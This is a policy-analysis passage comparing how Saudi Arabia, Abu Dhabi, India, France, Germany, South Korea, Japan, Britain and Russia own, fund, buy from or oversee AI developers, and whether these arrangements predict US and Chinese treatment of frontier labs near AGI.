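# Do middle powers' arrangements with their AI champions predict how the United States and China will treat their own labs?

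## The question and the terms it needs

Governments have very different relationships with the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence. Saudi Arabia launched its own company, HUMAIN, in May 2025 through its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF). PIF's *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025) describes HUMAIN as a "PIF-owned company" that will both operate and invest in AI. The state-controlled oil company Aramco has since bought 49% of it for $2.6 billion, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). PIF keeps the other 51%, so the Saudi state still controls HUMAIN.

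Private investors own the leading AI developers in the United States, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and politicians disagree about how far the government should own or control them. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take a 50% stake in each of the big AI companies. According to Dolan's Reuters column *Automatic for the people?*, President Donald Trump found the general idea interesting, and senior officials had already held preliminary talks with the companies about voluntarily giving up shares. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* opposes every version of the idea. The debate continued in October, when Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold.

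Saudi Arabia, India and other countries outside the United States and China have made arrangements with AI developers. Some observers think these arrangements show how any state may end up dealing with a lab on the verge of a decisive breakthrough. Others think those countries made them because they had no leading lab of their own, which would make them a poor guide to what the United States and China will do. Most of the terms in this dispute are ambiguous, especially "nationalization".

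### Who has the frontier

The breakthrough is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people do. Researchers disagree about the exact threshold, including whether physical work counts and whether the system has to match an ordinary professional or an outstanding one. A forecast about governments doesn't have to resolve all of these disagreements, because officials will act when they believe a lab is close to building something like AGI, whether or not it would meet a strict definition. The end state is the settled relation between state and lab that a forecaster expects at that point.

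The frontier means the most capable AI models at a given date and, by extension, the few firms able to train them. A model can be at the frontier one year and well behind it the next. Lawmakers want a fixed standard, and they have mostly settled on the amount of computation used in training. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general model on which other systems build) whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵, a tenth of California's threshold. Both thresholds measure ability only indirectly, and both will presumably become outdated as computation gets cheaper, but outsiders can estimate whether a developer exceeds them.

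*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the Californian threshold for this purpose. It uses published third-party estimates to determine whether any developer headquartered in a jurisdiction had trained a model at or above the threshold by 30 July 2026. France and Canada are boundary cases because Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but the estimated computation for those models is below the threshold.

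That leaves two leading powers, meaning states with frontier developers under their jurisdiction: the United States and, somewhat behind it, China. The other states are harder to name. "Middle power" is an old term in international relations, but scholars there have never agreed on how to define it. They have used military and material strength, regional influence, behaviour in multilateral bodies, and even how a country's diplomats describe their own state. Writers on AI governance use the term more narrowly, for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China.

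Schwab and colleagues think this still picks out the wrong group, because wealth is a poor guide to who matters in AI regulation. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. Schwab and colleagues therefore define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that currently hosts no frontier developer, so it cannot regulate a model's creation, but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how companies deploy the model. Their twenty jurisdictions range from Kenya and Peru to France, Japan and the European Union.

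Their definition suits a study of regulation. For a question about states and their labs, a state's resources matter more than its rule-making, so this report defines a middle power as a state with money, talent or industry for AI but no frontier developer under its jurisdiction. Saudi Arabia easily qualifies, although it is not among the twenty jurisdictions in the sample, which the researchers chose partly for regional spread and partly by which languages they could read. Kenya is a more doubtful case. Both definitions include the clause about having no frontier developer, and the rival claims depend on that clause.

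Even the clause "under its jurisdiction" is ambiguous. The United Kingdom is in the sample of middle powers, and Google DeepMind has its head office in London. But DeepMind belongs to the American company Alphabet, and The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lists it, without comment, among the labs that Washington might conceivably take over. "Under its jurisdiction" therefore has to mean something like "subject to its orders on the decisions that matter", which can be a matter of degree for a multinational company.

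An AI champion is a developer that a government singles out for support as the national supplier of AI. HUMAIN is one example. The term adapts "national champion", which in industrial policy means a firm that a government favours in the hope that it can compete with foreign rivals. An AI champion need not be state-owned or close to the frontier.

### Five dimensions of a state–lab relation

People who ask whether a government "controls" a lab usually run several questions together. It helps to take them one at a time:

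1. *Ownership* is the share of the developer that belongs to the state. In HUMAIN's case the state's wealth fund and its oil company hold all of it.
2. *Funding* is what the state puts in, as money or as computing power, whether or not it gets shares in return. India supports domestic developers with public money and computing power through a programme called the IndiaAI Mission, one of the examples given by Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*.
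3. *Purchasing* is what the state buys. The Pentagon and the American intelligence agencies use models from American labs, as The Cairo Review notes.
4. *Access* is what the state may inspect, or use before the public can. An American executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day channel through which labs can show the government new models before release.
5. *Decision rights* are the authority to decide whether, to whom and for what uses a developer releases a model. In 2026 the American government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, a model that Anthropic had already judged ready for release.

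The five can vary independently. For example, a government can own part of a lab without having any power over its releases, and it can have that power without owning shares. Consider an invented lab, Tarn, which has private founders and a new model ready for release. If the government owns 10% of Tarn in non-voting shares, it collects a tenth of any dividend but has no board seat and no right to see test results. The board can release the model without the minister knowing until the public does. If the government instead owns no shares, but a statute lets the minister forbid the release of any model that fails a security test, the minister can block the release when Tarn's model fails.

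Both halves of the example have real counterparts. In August 2025 the American government agreed to invest $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel for a 9.9% stake. Intel described the holding in a filing as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. The counterpart to the minister's ban is the restriction on Fable 5, though it followed no settled procedure like the one in Tarn's country. According to The Cairo Review, officials, cloud providers and labs appear to have improvised the decision.

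Some writers want to keep the dimensions separate. Kalash wants governments to hold any stake in an AI company through a separate public fund, with voting rights capped or suspended and no special power over what a model may say. Citizens would share in the profits, while regulators and courts would still treat the company like any other. A government can instead take a "golden share", a holding whose special rights are out of proportion to its size. The American government took one in U.S. Steel in 2025. It is one of the government's stakes in 41 companies, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

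The five are separable in principle but overlap in practice, and governments also have influence that none of them captures well. Trump called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, days before he announced the government's stake in the company. In November 2026 the board of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive after the president intervened. The government was still only considering whether to buy a stake at that time. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute raised a concern with CBS News about how ownership affects regulation, saying that a government that should act as a neutral referee acquires a personal stake in one of the teams. Kalash has the same worry about his own proposal, since a state that profits from an AI company may investigate it less eagerly.

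Ownership is therefore a bad proxy for the other four, though it is the easiest to look up. Two governments with identical shareholdings can have different power over what a lab does. Even a middle power that owns its champion outright has no decision rights over a frontier model that a foreign company trained. Schwab and colleagues describe middle powers as having to govern models "built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax".

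### Nationalization and soft nationalization

Nationalization, in the strict sense, is the transfer of a firm's ownership to the state. It is a change in the first of the five dimensions, though people who advocate or fear it normally assume that the other four will follow. The Cairo Review treats formal seizure as one extreme of a continuum and finds the word "nationalization" more confusing than helpful. It would instead ask who has custody of a frontier model, who may use it, and who has the authority to release it.

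In 2024 Cheng and Katzke, two researchers on AI governance, proposed a term for the rest of that continuum. They were responding to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who had predicted that the American government would gather frontier AI research into a single state project modeled on the Manhattan Project. Cheng and Katzke agreed with him that the government would be driven to take more and more control over the labs. They reasoned that private American labs led the field and would be among the first to build AI with transformative effects, that such AI would greatly affect national security, and that the government puts a very high priority on military and technological superiority.

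They disagreed with Aschenbrenner about the form state control would take. They argued that American policymakers would see outright nationalization as a threat to the country's lead, because it would remove the competition that had produced that lead. It would also be difficult to carry out, because some labs are tightly bound up with the rest of the business at companies worth more than a trillion dollars. Their main objection was that the government would not need it. They called the alternative soft nationalization, a process in which the state gradually gains control over privately owned labs through a series of policy levers.

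Cheng and Katzke's preliminary list has thirteen sets of levers, many of them graded from mild to severe. Under oversight, the government might begin by monitoring a lab's key figures, then inspect the lab, and finally station permanent liaison officers there. Under limits on development, it might require reports on large training runs, then approve them in advance, then license developers, and in an extreme case ban the work. Cheng and Katzke offered the list as a prediction and said they were not recommending any of the levers.

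The argument depends on the claim that levers short of ownership will be enough. If the government came to think they were not, the same premises about national security would equally support a full takeover. Cheng and Katzke accept this and keep total nationalization as a last resort. The concept is also so broad that it is difficult to test. They concede that the boundary between regulation and nationalization will become hazy, and if a duty to report training runs counts as a first step, a prediction of soft nationalization is hard to prove wrong. The prediction is testable only if the forecaster names a specific lever, such as a board seat or a veto over releases.

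Cheng and Katzke use "soft nationalization" to mean growing state control over a privately owned lab through successive legal, financial and purchasing measures, and this is the sense that fits the five dimensions. The R Street Institute uses the term for equity stakes or wealth-sharing partnerships, as opposed to outright government ownership. A passive holding like the one in Intel is a clear case in R Street's sense. In Cheng and Katzke's sense, it counts only to the extent that it gives the government some control, and a government that blocks a release without owning a share is a much better example.

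### The two rival claims

The first claim is that middle powers' arrangements with AI developers show the range of end states from which Washington and Beijing will choose once one of their own labs is close to AGI. The argument is that governments outside the United States and China have already owned, funded, bought from and partnered with AI developers, and that they did so to avoid depending on AI that somebody else controls, a motive every state shares.

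Kalash comes close to this when he surveys the United States, India, Europe, the Gulf states and China and concludes that "the impulse is the same". However, his subject is public stakes in AI companies, and he makes no forecast about AGI.

The opposing claim is that middle powers make these arrangements mostly because they have no frontier lab to give orders to, so they must buy, subsidize or partner to get advanced AI at all. On this view, their choices help predict what other states in the same position will do, but offer little evidence of how a state will treat a lab its laws already reach.

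*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a research paper from Chatham House, a policy institute in London, illustrates that position. It recommends that a middle power specialize in one part of the AI supply chain, align itself with one of the two superpowers, pool its sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries, but it doesn't list commanding a frontier lab as an option.

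The dispute is over what social scientists call a scope condition, a circumstance that must hold for a finding from one set of cases to apply to another. The claim that middle powers' arrangements preview what the United States and China will do depends on leading powers having the same motive as middle powers, despite their different circumstances. Opponents of this claim argue that a government with a frontier developer at home has different options for dealing with it, and so will make different choices.

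## What middle-power governments have arranged with AI developers

Governments outside the United States and China often speak of "sovereign AI", meaning AI they can use without depending on a foreign company or government. Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi pursue it through developers they own. India, France, Germany, South Korea and Japan have mostly put public money, computing power or contracts behind private companies, and Britain has signed agreements with foreign-owned labs. The sums are often public, at least roughly, but it is much harder to find out what a government may inspect or forbid.

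### Developers that belong to the state

Aramco's purchase of 49% of HUMAIN closed on 1 November 2026, about a year after Aramco and PIF signed a non-binding term sheet, as Arab News reported. Aramco is paying $2.6 billion in cash into HUMAIN during 2026, according to Abdel Azim (2026), in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*, so the deal funds the company as well as changing its ownership. Aramco is also handing over AI, computing and digital assets. The two shareholders have not disclosed the total value of the package, according to EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026). HUMAIN's value therefore can't be calculated by dividing $2.6 billion by 49%, which would give $5.3 billion.

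HUMAIN wants 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, told EnterpriseAM that the company was aiming for 1.7 gigawatts as early as 2027 and that he did not want to rely on shareholders to pay for the expansion. He plans to sign up customers and then use their contracts to attract debt and outside equity. A domestic infrastructure fund is seeking an initial $2.5 billion, and a separate fund would buy chips and other computing equipment. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) reported in September that HUMAIN was preparing for a possible stock-market listing but had not set a date or size.

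The Saudi state is also a customer. HUMAIN offers its services to government bodies, and Aramco intends to run industrial AI on HUMAIN's infrastructure. Neither the government bodies nor Aramco have published what they will pay. Jesse Marks, who runs the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, told EnterpriseAM that Saudi Arabia may be using the Aramco deal to coordinate its energy, finance and technology institutions to support a single industry. Or, he said, HUMAIN may be struggling to attract private money, in which case the deal only moves risk from one state-controlled institution to another. Nebius, an AI cloud company, has a preliminary agreement to take up to 50 megawatts at a planned campus in Neom, which is a little evidence of outside demand.

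Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister, became HUMAIN's chairman at its launch. He could very likely find out what a HUMAIN model can do and stop its release. But PIF and Aramco set out no procedure for such a decision when they announced their deal. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay on whether middle powers should build foundation models, reports that HUMAIN's Arabic models build on Llama 2, an older model that Meta made available for download. This means PIF and Aramco have also had little reason to set out a procedure. HUMAIN relies on foreign partners, including Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business and xAI, for more advanced technology.

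Abu Dhabi founded the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research institute, in 2020 as the research arm of its Advanced Technology Research Council. TII's own staff build the Falcon models. In 2024 the council pledged $300 million to a foundation that supports open-source Falcon models, but that isn't TII's budget for training them.

TII has shown publicly how a state-owned developer sets release terms. In 2023 it offered Falcon 40B under a licence that required larger commercial users to pay royalties, but within days it dropped the royalties and switched to a standard open-source licence. Later that year, it required companies to get permission before selling hosted access to the larger Falcon 180B. These were commercial choices about models that anyone could download, and TII cannot recall downloaded copies.

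Besides its arrangement for Falcon, the United Arab Emirates will host the first international site of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, in a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. Chatham House describes this as a trade in which the Emirates gave up hopes of full technological independence for privileged access to American AI.

### Sarvam and India's convertible support

Sarvam AI is a private company in Bengaluru, founded in 2023. It is unclear how much public support it has received, because published figures differ. The Indian government's Press Information Bureau, in *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), reports ₹246.72 crore (about $27 million; a crore is ten million) in financial and computing support. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore against a project cost of ₹246.71 crore.

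The smaller figure is 40% of the larger one, and 40% was the IndiaAI Mission's general subsidy rate for computing. The government then offered to cover the full cost for startups building foundation models, so the larger figure may be Sarvam's support under that offer. However, accounts of the rates differ, and a government explainer from the Press Information Bureau lists support of up to 25% of computing costs, through a mix of grants and equity.

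Most of the government's help came as computing power. It allocated Sarvam 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips owned by an Indian provider, Yotta Data Services. Private investors have put in far more money. Sarvam raised $234 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 billion (Sarvam, *Announcing Series B*, 2026). The Indian technology company HCLTech invested $150 million of that, according to Business Today's *Sarvam's next big bet*. Nvidia then led a $74 million extension. Even on the higher official figure, public support is less than a tenth of the $234 million round.

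The government's reported stake in Sarvam is small and may not exist yet. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission* reported an expected holding of 1–2%, through instruments that are linked to the computing subsidy and would convert into shares. Hindustan Times' *Should the government own a piece of AI companies?* put the likely figure at 1%. These estimates are roughly consistent with a $1.5 billion valuation, at which ₹98.68 crore would buy about 0.7% of the company and ₹246.72 crore about 1.8%, before any discount.

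Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar told Das, in *Sarvam open to govt owning stake in frontier model firms*, that the company was open to government ownership. But in July 2026 the stake was still only a reported proposal, according to Raj's *What Centre's proposed stake in Sarvam means for India's AI ambitions*. Hindustan Times expected the conversion when Sarvam completed its funding round, and Nvidia's extension took that round past its $300 million target. Neither Sarvam nor the government appears to have announced a conversion since. Venture Intelligence's *PE-VC Fund Investments* lists holdings after the extension for the founders (38.44%), Nvidia (1.66%) and another new investor. It mentions no state holding, but it is not a full list of shareholders, so it doesn't rule one out.

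India has been more explicit with Soket AI, a smaller developer in the same programme. The government is committing $21 million of the company's $27 million seed round, according to Mint's *Centre leads Soket AI’s $27 million seed round amid sovereign AI push*. Abhishek Upperwal, Soket's chief executive, said the money will convert into shares, at a discount for the government, when the company next raises funds at a set valuation. The size of the state's stake won't be known until then.

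Public bodies are also working with Sarvam. The authority that runs Aadhaar, India's digital identity system, is putting Sarvam's voice and fraud-detection tools on its own servers. The state of Odisha is building a 50-megawatt computing centre with the company, and the state of Tamil Nadu is building a 20-megawatt one. In October 2026 Sarvam signed a framework agreement with the Integrated Defence Staff, the joint headquarters of India's armed forces, to develop AI for the army, navy and air force, including decision-support tools. The published accounts of these deals give no contract values.

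A dispute in November 2026 gave some idea of how much the government sees and how far it wants to interfere. Sarvam had launched Token Factory, a service that sells access to open models, including China's DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. Critics objected that a company with public support for an Indian model should not sell Chinese ones. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the electronics and IT ministry, replied that AI companies need revenue and that hosting open models broke none of the India AI Mission's principles (Aryan, 2026, *Sarvam hosting China AI models doesn't violate India AI Mission*). The ministry would keep supporting Sarvam's work on a trillion-parameter model.

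According to NDTV's *No Misuse Of IndiaAI Support By Sarvam AI*, Krishnan also said that Sarvam had told the government about the plan, and that his view of it rested partly on what the company had said. This gives the government some access to information, but it depends on the company volunteering it. Krishnan did not mention a right to inspect Sarvam's models or approve its products.

In April 2025 the government chose Sarvam to develop an open-source model with 120 billion parameters (Press Information Bureau, 2025). The open-source commitment is the closest thing to a public term on release. It constrains what Sarvam may do with the model, but it favours release and gives the ministry no way to hold the model back if tests find something dangerous.

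### Other private champions in Europe and Asia

The French state plays a smaller role in Mistral than the company's reputation as a national champion might suggest. Bpifrance, the state investment bank, has been a shareholder since Mistral's first funding round in 2023, but the size of its holding is not public. The largest outside investment came from ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, which paid €1.3 billion for about 11% of the company in September 2025, at a valuation of €11.7 billion. In January 2026, the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models. The ministry did not disclose the agreement's value.

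The European Commission has the most explicit legal power over Mistral's releases. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It may evaluate a model, including through its source code, and may ask the provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict the model's distribution or withdraw it. A provider that refuses risks a fine. These powers apply to any provider selling in the EU, regardless of its nationality or ownership.

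Germany's Aleph Alpha, founded in Heidelberg in 2019, was for a while the country's answer to OpenAI. In November 2023 it announced funding of more than $500 million, mostly from German businesses, including the retailer Schwarz Group and the engineering company Bosch. Much of that was research funding rather than payment for shares. Public authorities were mainly customers. For instance, the state government of Baden-Württemberg used Aleph Alpha's technology in an assistant for its civil servants. In 2024 the company moved away from competing on large models.

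In April 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere agreed to buy the German developer. Canada had committed up to C$240 million in 2024 to help Cohere secure computing power at home. Germany has a say in who owns the developer it hosts, because its foreign-investment rules let the economics ministry review purchases of AI companies by buyers from outside the EU. The AI Act covers the models themselves, and it applies to Cohere in Europe just as it does to Mistral.

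South Korea has made its developers compete for support. The science ministry chose five teams in August 2025, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage, and offered them computing power, data and help with hiring. The government had set aside about ₩530 billion ($390 million) for the project, a small part of the $75 billion investment in sovereign AI that, according to Chatham House, it announced in June 2025. The ministry planned to evaluate the teams about every six months and narrow the field to two.

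In the first round of eliminations, in January 2026, the ministry dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI, then opened a place for a new entrant, Motif Technologies. Naver, South Korea's biggest internet company, was dropped partly because it had used a component from Alibaba's Qwen models, when the rules required teams to train their own models from scratch. The ministry can therefore see a good deal of what the teams have built and impose conditions on how they build it. Its sanction is to withdraw support, so Naver remained free to develop and release models without it.

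The contest does not require teams to give the state shares, although the state-owned Korea Development Bank has separately invested in Upstage. The AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, places safety duties on developers of the largest models, whether or not they are in the contest.

Japan has spread its money more widely. In 2024 the economy ministry approved subsidies of up to ¥72.5 billion for five companies building AI computing centres, with the largest share going to Sakura Internet, and later up to ¥42.1 billion for SoftBank. A second programme, GENIAC, pays part of the computing costs of companies that train foundation models. The ministry gets no shares in return for these grants. It receives the usual reports on the projects it funds, but GENIAC's purpose is to develop models, not to screen them for danger.

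By 2026 Japan was moving closer to having a single champion. SoftBank, Sony and Honda are backing a National Foundation Model Initiative, according to *Against Comparative Advantage*, and Japanese media reported in late 2025 that the government planned about ¥1 trillion of support over five years for a domestic developer. Japan still uses Nvidia's chips and American cloud providers and frontier models, in what Chatham House describes as a hedging strategy.

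### Britain's agreements with foreign labs

Britain considered building a national model and decided against it. A member of the government's Foundation Model Taskforce recalls, in *Against Comparative Advantage*, that the team judged "BritGPT" a poor use of taxpayers' money. Britain had already lost its most obvious champion, DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 for more than $500 million. Chatham House now counts the sale as a major strategic loss.

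Britain has instead signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic (February 2025), Cohere (June 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025). Unlike most of the contracts above, the texts are public. They cover the use of AI in public services, scientific research, investment in Britain and cooperation on security. In the OpenAI memorandum, for example, both sides agree to explore where the government might deploy OpenAI's models and to share technical information. The memorandum is not legally binding, sets no price and gives the government no shares.

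Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested models from several American developers before release, looking for abilities such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. This is unusual access for a country that owns none of these labs. The labs take part voluntarily, and no statute lets the institute demand a model. If the results alarm it, the institute can tell the developer and ministers what it found, but it cannot stop the release. The developer decides what to do.

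### Yandex, an awkward case

Russia is a poor fit for the term "middle power", though its company Yandex often comes up in discussions of states and technology companies. Russia technically meets the definition because it has AI developers but no known frontier one. However, it is a nuclear-armed state under heavy sanctions, which limit its access to advanced chips.

Yandex runs Russia's leading search engine and trains its own language models. Until 2024 its parent company was Dutch and listed in New York. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the parent agreed to sell the Russian business to a group of managers and Russian investors, including a fund owned by the oil company Lukoil. The price was 475 billion roubles, about $5.2 billion at the time, after a discount of at least half that Moscow required from sellers based in countries it considered unfriendly. The sale needed government approval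 and closed in July 2024. The Dutch parent kept several businesses outside Russia and renamed itself Nebius, the company that may now rent capacity from HUMAIN.

The Russian state reshaped Yandex's ownership without becoming its declared owner. It had already gained influence over the company through a 2019 restructuring, which gave a new Public Interest Foundation special rights, including a veto over large share purchases and over deals involving Russians' personal data or important intellectual property. Those rights protected national control of the company and its data, but did not address whether a particular AI model was safe to release.

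### The cases compared

In the table, "not public" means that an arrangement exists but its terms or value are undisclosed. "None announced" means that neither the government nor the developer has announced such a term, though a secret contract could contain one.

| Case | Ownership | Funding | Purchasing | Access | Decision rights over release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAIN (Saudi Arabia) | PIF 51%, Aramco 49% | $2.6bn cash from Aramco in 2026, plus assets of undisclosed value | Aramco and government bodies; prices not public | Through the owners; terms not public | Through the owners; no procedure announced |
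| TII (Abu Dhabi) | Government institute | $300m pledged for the Falcon foundation; full model budget not public | Internal use; terms not public | Direct | The institute sets the licence; no danger rule announced |
| Sarvam (India) | Reported 1–2% stake, conversion unconfirmed | ₹246.72 crore, or ₹98.68 crore in another account | Identity authority, states, armed forces; prices not public | Company informs the ministry; no inspection right announced | Commitment to an open model; no veto announced |
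| Mistral (France) | Bpifrance minority stake, size not public | Bpifrance investment, amount not public | Armed forces agreement; value not public | European Commission may evaluate models | Commission may seek restriction or withdrawal; no French veto announced |
| Aleph Alpha (Germany), sale to Cohere agreed | Private | Mainly private; Canada committed up to C$240m to Cohere | German public bodies; total not public | European Commission may evaluate models | Commission powers as for Mistral; Germany may review the sale |
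| South Korea's contest | None required; state bank invested in Upstage | About ₩530bn planned | None required by the contest | Regular evaluation by the ministry | Ministry may end support; no veto announced |
| Japan's subsidies | None required | Up to ¥72.5bn to five firms and ¥42.1bn to SoftBank in 2024 | Separate from the subsidies | Project reporting | None announced |
| Britain's agreements | None | None under the memoranda | Possible public-sector use; no price in the memoranda | Voluntary testing before release | None |
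| Yandex (Russia) | Private Russian investors since 2024 | Not public | Not public | Not public | Special rights over share and data deals; none announced over models |

The ownership and funding columns are the fullest, largely because companies announce investors and governments announce budgets. But the figures measure different things, so adding them up or ranking the governments by generosity would be misleading. Aramco's $2.6 billion is cash for a company, Japan's subsidies are maximum grant amounts, and Sarvam's support is largely time on chips it doesn't own.

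Public information about government purchasing is less complete. Outsiders can usually learn that an agency has signed an agreement and how it hopes to use the AI, but almost never the price. These gaps matter most for Sarvam and Mistral, where military contracts could eventually give the government more influence than a small shareholding would. Without seeing the contracts, outsiders cannot tell whether they include a right to examine the model, a guarantee of continued service, or neither.

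Government access to models is clearest where a public institution checks them, as the AI Security Institute does in Britain, the science ministry in South Korea, and the Commission in the EU. South Korea's evaluations mostly test whether a model performs well enough and was developed domestically, so passing one is not much evidence that the model is safe. The governments of Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi presumably have access because they own the developers, but neither has published what its officials examine before a release.

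The last column has almost no entries on who can stop the release of a dangerous model, the question that matters most near AGI. Only the EU has a published legal power that clearly covers this, and that power is new and belongs to a regulator rather than a champion's home government. The Gulf states could use their authority as owners, but they have announced no test for when they would. India, South Korea and Japan can threaten to withdraw support, which would hurt a struggling startup much more than a rich company. As far as the public record shows, none of these governments has yet stopped its champion from releasing a model on the grounds that it was too dangerous.

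A country's access to a foreign frontier model can depend on another government. When Anthropic restricted Mythos, a model with strong cyber abilities, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly used a trip to Japan to tell the government which Japanese banks would get access, according to *Against Comparative Advantage*.

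## The argument that these cases show the range of possible end states

The nine arrangements in the table have little in common. For people who see them as a preview of American and Chinese policy, this variety is the point, because it suggests that governments have already tried most of the options. Stated in full, their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. States want similar things from AI.
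2. There are only a few ways for a state to get them from a developer.
3. Middle powers have already tried most of those ways.
4. So when a lab in a leading power is close to AGI, its government will settle on one of the arrangements middle powers have tried, or on a mixture of them.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is only probable. Middle powers may have tried most of the options but not the one the United States or China will choose.

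### Do states want the same thing?

The closest published argument to this one is Kalash's July 2026 essay. He thinks that people who ask whether governments will seize OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind are watching for the wrong event. He considers seizure unlikely in most democracies and says nationalization normally starts with smaller measures, such as equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government contracts, export controls, the allocation of computing power, public wealth funds and national-security vetoes. If these count, he says, the nationalization of AI has already begun.

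Kalash draws his evidence from both leading and middle powers. Besides the American stake in Intel, the reported talks about one in OpenAI and India's support for Sarvam, he cites broader policies. The European Union is raising capital for large public computing centres, and Britain treats data centres as critical national infrastructure. The Gulf states invest through their sovereign wealth funds, and China pursues AI infrastructure as an industrial and geopolitical project. Kalash attributes all of this to one motive, which is that no serious state wants its economy, defence and public services to depend entirely on "private or foreign intelligence infrastructure".

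But "private or foreign" covers two different worries. Saudi Arabia and India worry mainly about foreign suppliers. The leading labs are American, so the United States has much less reason to worry about that, and its concern is that the labs are private. A government that fears foreign suppliers may be content with a private company at home, as India seems to be with Sarvam, but one that fears private suppliers will want shares, contracts or legal powers over companies it already hosts. Both kinds of government might buy shares, but they would probably want different rights attached.

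Kalash includes the United States and China among his cases from the start, so he doesn't need to infer their behaviour from that of middle powers. He makes no forecast about AGI and doesn't claim that his list of measures is complete. The passive stake in a separate fund, which he describes in most detail, is a recommendation. He leaves open whether public participation will arrive deliberately and democratically or through crisis and backroom deals. This matters a great deal for a forecast about AGI, because a government that believes a lab is about to build AGI may well be acting in a crisis.

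*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) supports the premise about motives by comparing technologies instead of countries. It claims that governments gained authority over the national-security uses of every dual-use technology (one with both civilian and military uses) that materially changed the balance of power between states, whether the technology began in public or private hands. If the pattern holds, Washington and Beijing will both insist on authority over military uses of AI. However, the paper also notes that the paths to government control differed from one technology to the next, so the pattern gives little guidance on who will own a lab or who will decide whether the public gets its models.

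### How many options are there?

The number of options depends on how finely one describes them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, gives three examples of how the American government might create a national AI project: nationalizing the developers, building its own project, or forming a public-private partnership. Middle powers provide examples of the last two. Abu Dhabi has its own project, and various kinds of partnership are widespread. But none of the governments in the table has nationalized an existing private developer, since HUMAIN and TII were state-owned from the start.

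The list of possible end states gets much longer if the forecaster wants to know about all five dimensions of the relation. If each dimension has only two settings, such as whether the state owns a majority or whether it can stop a release, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible arrangements. With three settings each, there are 3⁵ = 243. Some combinations make no practical sense, but nine cases can cover at most nine of the rest. Broad labels such as "partnership" keep the list short, but two partnerships can differ on who may stop a dangerous release.

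The phrase "or a mixture of them" makes the conclusion safer but less informative. If Washington took a tenth of a lab's shares, signed an exclusive military contract with it and gave a regulator the power to withdraw its models, a supporter of the argument could match each part to some middle power's arrangement. Supporters could probably do the same with almost any outcome afterwards. To make the claim testable, the forecaster would have to say in advance which mixtures count and which outcomes would prove the forecast wrong.

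### What "predict" can mean

Someone who says that the middle-power cases predict American policy may mean that an arrangement is possible in the United States, that a mechanism seen elsewhere will work the same way there, or that the arrangement is likely. These claims need different evidence, and it is easy to show that an arrangement is possible and then treat it as likely.

A single case can show that an arrangement is possible somewhere. HUMAIN shows that a state can own an AI developer outright and still do business with private American technology companies, but it doesn't show that the American government could do the same with OpenAI. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* values a 5% stake at nearly $43 billion, based on a company valuation of $852 billion. At that valuation, 51% would cost about $435 billion, more than 160 times the cash that Aramco paid for its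 share of HUMAIN. There are legal differences too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants each large American AI developer to put 5% of its shares into a public fund, and SAN expects that creating the fund would require an act of Congress.

American history is a better guide than the middle-power cases to what is possible in America. During the financial crisis of the late 2000s, according to SAN, the government invested $242 billion in the carmakers General Motors and Chrysler and the insurer AIG, and sold its shares after the companies had recovered. For a time it owned most of General Motors. This already shows that Washington can hold a majority of a large company, so the middle-power cases add very little evidence about what is possible.

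The middle-power cases could add more about mechanisms. Slough and Tyson (2024) argue in *External Validity and Evidence Accumulation* that it is unclear why even a well-established result in one place should be informative about another unless a common mechanism is at work in both. They therefore treat external validity, or whether a result holds beyond the setting where researchers found it, as a property of the mechanism and not of any single finding.

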